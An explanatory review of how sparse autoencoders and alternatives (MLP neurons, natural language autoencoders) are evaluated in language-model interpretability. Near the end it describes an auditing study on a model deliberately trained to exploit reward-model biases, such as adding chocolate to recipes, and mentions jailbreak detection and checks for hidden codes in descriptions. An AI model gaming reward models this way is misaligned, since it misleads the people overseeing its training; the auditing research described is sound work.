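A learned component of at most 0.31 raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and accounts for most of the gain in causal editing. The Soft-Frozen Decoder is therefore closer to a lightly trained dictionary than to a random one, and three of the four headline figures come from it. The team interprets the results differently. They stress that probing and editing scores barely fall as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95, and suspect that ordinary training is also "lazy", meaning it gets most of its results from small adjustments to random directions. In one JumpReLU autoencoder, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions had moved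 little from their starting points.

### Why random directions can score well

**Explained variance** can be high just because a dictionary has many directions to choose from, as the artificial data showed. Even so, the fully frozen dictionaries score lower than the trained one. The Frozen Decoder leaves 43% of the variance unexplained, about three times as much as full training does.

**Interpretability** is the accuracy of a guessing test. GPT-4o-mini describes a latent from up to 15 texts that activate it strongly. A second instance sees only the description and 100 new texts, half of which activate the latent, and guesses which ones do. Chance is 0.5, and the score is an average over 200 randomly chosen live latents. The test uses only a latent's activations, not its dictionary direction. With either kind of frozen decoder, training can still find encoder directions that respond to real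 properties of the text, so a high score can be genuine. The Frozen Encoder's directions are fixed, so training can't improve them, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

The score is hard to obtain without sparsity. In a similar test, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports 0.565 for the neurons of an ordinary small transformer and 0.866 for those of a transformer that allows only a few active neurons at a time. Making the ordinary transformer as wide as the sparse one raised its score only to 0.667. The frozen autoencoders may succeed largely because they are as sparse as the trained ones.

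**Sparse probing** tests whether single latents, or small groups of them, correspond to known concepts, such as a profession, a programming language or a news topic. For each concept, the method compares each latent's average activation on texts with and without the concept. It then trains a simple classifier on the latent with the largest difference, or on the five with the largest differences, and reports the classifier's accuracy.

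Chance plays a large role when the best of 73,728 latents is chosen. Suppose two groups of texts differ by 10 standard deviations along one direction, with equal noise in every direction. A random direction typically has a similarity of 0.02 with it, so it separates the groups by 0.2 standard deviations and classifies 54% of texts correctly. The best of 73,728 random directions has a similarity of about 0.09 and classifies 67% correctly. The numbers are invented, but the result is close to the 0.64 of the Frozen Encoder, whose latents read along random directions.

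**Causal editing** measures whether changing some latents changes one fact and leaves others alone. The RAVEL test replaces some of the latent activations of a token such as "Paris" with those of another token, such as "Tokyo". A trained on-off mask determines which latents to replace. After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still states that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

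An edit that does nothing would therefore score about 0.5, since it never changes the intended fact and always preserves the rest. In the Llama results, one Frozen Decoder explained none of the variance and probed at chance level, yet scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained autoencoder. The score hardly distinguishes between autoencoders at that layer. The scores differ more at layer 12 of Gemma, where the Frozen Decoder scores 0.55, close to the value for doing nothing, and the fully trained autoencoder scores 0.72.

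### Weak scores and meaningless dictionaries

If a partly random dictionary scores as well as a trained one, the score is not evidence for or against the trained directions being meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their results a critique of how people evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three baselines and compare the gaps on each score.

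Evidence about individual latents, such as Bricken and colleagues' checks on their Arabic-script latent, does not depend on these averages. But we can infer little from it about the thousands of other latents, especially since many latents learned with one random seed don't appear in dictionaries trained with another.

### Randomising the language model

Another control is to train the autoencoder normally, but on activations from a language model with random weights. This tests whether the latents reflect something the language model has learned or only patterns in the text.

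Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer transformer, which preserves the distribution of the weights but destroys their arrangement. Many of the latents learned from the shuffled model responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the team could not interpret them. They concluded that training the transformer had created richer structure than the tokens alone would supply.

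In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report a result that seems to contradict this. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. In one version, they replaced the weights in every matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They used Llama 3.1 70B to generate explanations for 100 latents from each autoencoder, then to classify, based on each explanation, whether the marked tokens in a text were those where the latent was active. For the largest model, the scores on this task for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers.

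In a control version, every token received a new random vector each time it occurred. Scores then fell almost to chance. The high scores thus seem to depend on each token having a consistent vector, which even a random transformer can pass on. If $x = \sum_i z_i d_i$, multiplying by a random matrix $M$ gives

$$Mx = \sum_i z_i \,(M d_i),$$

so the directions change but the sparse code stays the same. A transformer also has nonlinear steps, and in the team's small experiments a random MLP seemed to make its input somewhat sparser. They leave open how much each effect contributes.

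To see what the scores were missing, they measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t .$$

Entropy is 0 for a latent that responds to one token and 2.08 for one that responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in randomised ones, where typical latents responded to "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their explanations.

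The two studies therefore agree that a random transformer contains largely single-token latents. These are very easy to explain, so they score well in an automated test, but they disappoint a person looking for anything more abstract. That would also explain why Bricken and colleagues' shuffled transformer had surprisingly high automated scores. Model size also matters, since Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between trained and random versions of the smallest models, and Anthropic's transformer was smaller still.

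### Latents against linear probes

A more practical test is whether latents do a job better than simpler tools. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran this test with 113 yes-or-no tasks. Each task was to detect a known property from Gemma 2 9B's activations, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player.

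Each autoencoder probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard methods that work on the activation vector itself, including an ordinary logistic regression. For each task, the researchers selected the baseline with the best results on validation data and measured it on new data, then repeated the process with the autoencoder probes added to the options. This imitates the situation of someone who has one more tool available but cannot see the test results in advance.

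With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team had expected latents to help mainly in harder conditions, where a classifier that uses a few meaningful quantities should be less likely to fit accidents in the data. They tried the following:

- as few as two training examples
- classes as unequal as 5% and 95%
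- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples
- test data of a different kind, such as the same task in another language

In the first three conditions, autoencoder probes brought no meaningful improvement on average. In the last, which covered eight tasks, they often did worse than logistic regression, partly because some latents had only an accidental connection to the task. For example, the top eight latents for detecting the phrase "living room" included one for "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024. The AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

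Newer autoencoder designs do not clearly change these results. The team's follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that better reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on tasks like these.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well probes detect harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, using new jailbreaks, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards. Their post, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, reports that linear probes on the activation vectors performed "nearly perfectly" and that probes on latents did worse.

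Part of the reason is that a reconstruction contains less information than the original vector, as Peng and colleagues point out in their position paper. A probe on the full vector can use what the autoencoder dropped. The same paper describes an evaluation by Wu and colleagues on 500 concepts, in which four simpler methods detected concepts better than autoencoders did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than autoencoders at making a model bring up a chosen subject.

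Researchers disagree about whether such results count against the decomposition itself. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued in the discussion of the Google DeepMind post that even a perfect decomposition might not make probes generalise better. On this view, the experiments test a claim about classifiers, that they do better when they depend on few concepts, rather than a claim about autoencoders. A member of the Google DeepMind team answered that equal or slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that a clear gap suggests the latents have missed the right concept. The team's decision to cut back its autoencoder research was also based on several other failures and on faults such as absorption.

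Marks thinks a fairer test is to let a person choose which latents to remove based on what they mean. In one such experiment, people used latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted professions, without any examples labelled by gender. It later turned out that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepted that the task was easier than it had seemed, but still thought interpretability could help when there is no labelled data to isolate a concept.

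### Finding concepts nobody specified

In a position paper first posted in June 2025, Peng and colleagues argue that these negative results concern only one kind of use: detection and steering, where a person names the concept in advance. They argue that autoencoders have an advantage when the goal is to discover unknown concepts.

Movva and colleagues' main example uses a large set of news headlines and the number of readers each attracted. They trained an autoencoder on text embeddings, selected the latents that best predicted readership, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions served as hypotheses about what attracts readers. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models, direct prompting or the embeddings without an autoencoder, and people rated them more helpful.

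Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of the autoencoder to study how a model writes rhymes. The model's first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were already active, which suggested that it had planned how that line would end. Interventions on the model supported this.

Unreliable latents do less harm when they are used to suggest hypotheses than when they are used for detection, where every failure of the latent is an error in the result. Researchers can check a hypothesis without the latent that suggested it. For example, if a latent suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, they can label the headlines directly and test whether those about protests attract more readers.

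This is a good reason not to judge autoencoders by probing alone, but their use for discovery should still be compared with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents for discovery, finding mislabelled data and misleading correlations in datasets, and then got similar results without autoencoders. The null test applies to discovery too. The comparison on headlines did not include an autoencoder with a frozen decoder, so it does not show that learned directions are necessary.

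### Supposed reasoning latents

Discovery also requires describing the findings accurately. Several studies had looked for latents that represent reasoning by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text. But words such as "wait" and "therefore" are also typical of these solutions, so a latent that detects one of these words would pass the same test.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, explain why a sparsity penalty could favour such words. An L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.8$ subtracts 0.4 from the strength of each direction, so a cue of strength 1 shrinks to 0.6. Suppose the rest of the reasoning varies from text to text and has a total length of 1, spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions. Each direction then has a strength of only 0.1, and the penalty removes them all.

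They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, mostly with Gemma 3 and the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders. For each combination, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each latent, usually three, into passages of ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active, including those with weak effects. In the main experiments, on three models, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of the latents.

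For each latent that passed, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what it detected and wrote counterexamples, including texts without reasoning that should activate it and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. Ma and colleagues examined 248 latents this way and judged none to be a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". Strengthening three of the top latents in Gemma 3 12B never improved the model's accuracy on two sets of hard questions, and in one case lowered it from 37.9% to 13.6%.

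The test was strict, since a genuine reasoning latent had to withstand both kinds of counterexample over as many as ten rounds. Huang and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 also suggest that latents of every kind may often fail on paraphrases. The results are therefore strong evidence against labelling any one of these latents "reasoning", but they don't show whether the model represents reasoning across many latents at once.

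## MLP neurons and text descriptions: alternatives to an overcomplete dictionary

All the autoencoders described so far are based on the assumption that a language model's own units are too entangled to interpret directly. In the autumn of 2026, several researchers disputed this for MLP neurons. Earlier that year, a team at Anthropic had built an autoencoder without a dictionary, in which one language model describes an activation vector in words and another reconstructs the vector from the description.

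### What one neuron adds

In many current language models, each MLP neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. If $h$ is the vector that enters the MLP, then

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot h)\,(u_i \cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i\, w_i .$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, so the first reading works as a gate. When the first reading is far below zero, the neuron adds almost nothing. When it is positive, the activation $a_i$ has the same sign as the second reading. The output vector $w_i$ is the same for every input.

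The second equation has the same form as an autoencoder's decoder. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons per layer and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors already form an overcomplete dictionary for the MLP's output, with an expansion factor of 3.5. The model computes the code itself, with no reconstruction error. But hardly any $a_i$ is exactly zero, and many are negative. The neurons can replace a learned dictionary only if few of them matter at once and a person can say what those neurons represent.

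### A second look at the classic evidence

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. The best-known example came from the image-recognition network InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah found this circuit in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no second published example.

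The other evidence was InceptionV1's last layer, where almost no neurons made sense. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and found 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons that responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but didn't combine unrelated things.

The essay proposes that neurons in language models grow by "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. A preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. About 90% of these cases had one main function, and about 7% had two related ones.

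These figures look very different from the median score of 0 out of 14 that neurons received in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model. The newer model is much larger, but the standard for judging neurons has also changed. The 2023 rater saw examples from the whole range of activation, whereas Cammarata notes that the new percentages depend on how many of the weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. It doesn't contradict the toy-model results, which showed that training can produce superposition but didn't measure how often it does.

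### Sparse, describable and predictable

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more exact measurements. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends every token to a few of them.

To measure sparsity, the team kept only the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts for each token and layer. Setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

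To find out what a neuron does, one study traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the resulting small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The number of modes found depends on the grouping method, and the study includes random directions as a control.

AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. The team tested the descriptions in three ways:

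- A judge model used them to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model used them to simulate strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of an ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- A model used them to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

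The 95% score is the least informative of these results because random text is an easy comparison. In a similar guessing test on Gemma 2 2B, latents from mostly random dictionaries scored 87%. A vague description is less likely to pass the simulation, but the simulation covers only strong activations. The neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

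The 92.2% also depends on which neurons are counted. Every token passes through one additional "shared" expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calculates that with this expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. If all neurons are ranked together, it needs 12%.

The same group measured 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Needing a smaller share of neurons therefore does not make a large model's computation short enough to read. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens together.

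The results may also depend on the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants the same measurements on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. People want interpretability partly for such unusual inputs, where a neuron's description could fail even if it is accurate on ordinary text.

### Unrelated inputs, one output

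Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. On both prompts, it makes the token "John" more likely. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automated description of when it activates does not mention John.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

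This is compatible with a neuron firing on unrelated inputs because the neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector. The John neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative. If the activation is −3 on one prompt and −2 on the other (invented numbers), the neuron adds $-3w$ and $-2w$, which differ only in length. The inputs are alike in that the same addition is useful for both.

A fixed vector can still mix concepts. If $w$ were the sum of the directions for "John" and "violin", the neuron would add both every time. The 1% figure is evidence that such mixtures are rare. It excludes neurons that add one concept when their activation is positive and another when it is negative, since these neurons never add both at once.

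The result also depends on the method used to read an output vector. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector changes a later vector in the model. The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions, some of which contribute noise, as Anthropic explained in an October 2026 update. The lens outputs a list of tokens, so it could miss a contribution that no token expresses well.

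Two further findings are relevant to older objections to neurons. First, a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Second, making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

The sequel, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoder latents also underperformed linear probes. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods, without needing labels or a dictionary.

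### The case for a dictionary

These results do not carry over to the residual stream, whose entries, unlike neurons, depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the axes matter. They looked for the units that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" over "is" after "The parents", set all other units to their average values, and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output, which lie along the residual stream's axes. Using the activations $a_i$ instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for ranking the units, about 200 neurons were enough to control the behaviour almost completely, which matches the sparsity of circuits built from autoencoder latents. Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, but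 the results show that the earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage.

Clean MLP neurons may even strengthen the argument for a dictionary on the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so about 459,000 neurons write to the same 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. Attention and the token embeddings also write there. If each neuron adds one distinct concept, their output vectors must overlap heavily. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) also expects something like superposition in the residual stream, because the need for compression is much greater there, but argues that it would cause too much interference in the MLP neurons.

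Running the model and recording every neuron shows what the MLPs wrote at one token, without any need to decode the sum. But attention also adds mixtures of vectors from other tokens, and the record is very long. For the largest Gemma 3 model, 286,000 neurons per token is about 4,600 per layer, while Google DeepMind recommends autoencoders with 30 to 60 active latents. A latent can also combine into one number what many neurons have written in the same direction.

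The shorter list leaves more out. Keeping only those 286,000 neurons raises loss by 2.9% with every layer affected, whereas autoencoder reconstructions at only seven layers of Llama-3.1-8B raised its loss to 7.83 before Chen and colleagues adapted the model. It now makes sense to try the neurons first when asking what an MLP computes. But none of these studies removes the need for some way of decomposing a residual-stream vector to find out what it holds.

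### A description in place of a code

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do decompose the residual stream, but into sentences. Their autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer (AV) receives the activation vector $x$ in place of one token's embedding and writes a description $t$. The reconstructor (AR), which has only the layers up to the one that $x$ comes from, reads the description and estimates $x$. Training minimises

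$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathrm{AR}(t) \rVert_2^2, \qquad t \sim \mathrm{AV}(x).$$

An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received an activation vector as input. The team had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of many texts, then trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation vector at the end of the corresponding text. They trained the reconstructor to produce the vector from the summary. This training alone gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4.

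The second stage uses reinforcement learning because gradients cannot pass through a choice of words. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes the descriptions with lower reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Explained variance reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require readable text, and in early runs without the summaries, some verbalizers produced garbled text that still reconstructed well. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps prevent this. To look for hidden codes, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the explained variance only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' plain meaning.

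| | Sparse autoencoder | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| What a person reads | active latents, which someone first has to interpret | a few short paragraphs |
| How the reconstruction is computed | a weighted sum of fixed directions | a language model reads the text, and a linear map with a bias turns its last vector into the estimate |
| Work per activation vector | one pass through the encoder | writing about 500 tokens |
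| How an explanation can be wrong | a misleading label, or a latent that is off when its concept is present | a false statement, or an inference that goes beyond the vector |

Describing an activation in text takes far more computation than encoding it with a sparse autoencoder. Writing a 500-token description with Gemma 3 27B takes roughly 13.5 trillion multiplications, assuming one per parameter per token. An encoder with 262,144 latents takes about 1.4 billion, a ten-thousandth as many. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning for the Gemma model took 36 hours on 16 H100 GPUs.

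Single latents are also easier to test. One can subtract $z_i d_i$ from $x$ and know exactly what has changed. With text, one edits the description and uses the difference between the two reconstructions,

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(t_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(t),$$

as a steering direction. In the rhyme that begins with "grab it", the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, in a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation vector. Adding $\Delta$ made the model end the couplet with "mouse" or "house", but the steering succeeded only about half the time.

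### Errors in the descriptions

The descriptions often contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

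Reconstruction error is not a reliable way to identify false claims in an explanation. Deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one on average, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims. False claims related to the topic also helped to rebuild the vector more than unrelated ones, presumably because naming the wrong king from the right dynasty still moves the estimate in roughly the right direction. Low error therefore does not prove that an explanation is true, just as it did not prove that a dictionary had the right directions.

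An encoder can't make up details in this way, because it only takes dot products and applies a threshold, but its vocabulary is fixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two methods on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that another team had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. An AI agent had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with the verbalizer could identify the cause without access to the training data, but autoencoder latents did not reliably help. The latents included one for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, because the autoencoder's training text did not cover the subject.

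The verbalizer had an advantage in this comparison because it started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held what that model had learned about reward-model bias. When a description names the bias, the knowledge may come from the activation vector, the verbalizer's weights, or both. This uncertainty hardly matters to an auditor looking for leads, who can check them with other methods. It matters more to someone who wants to know what a particular vector contains, because the verbalizer gives no way to trace a sentence back to a part of the vector.
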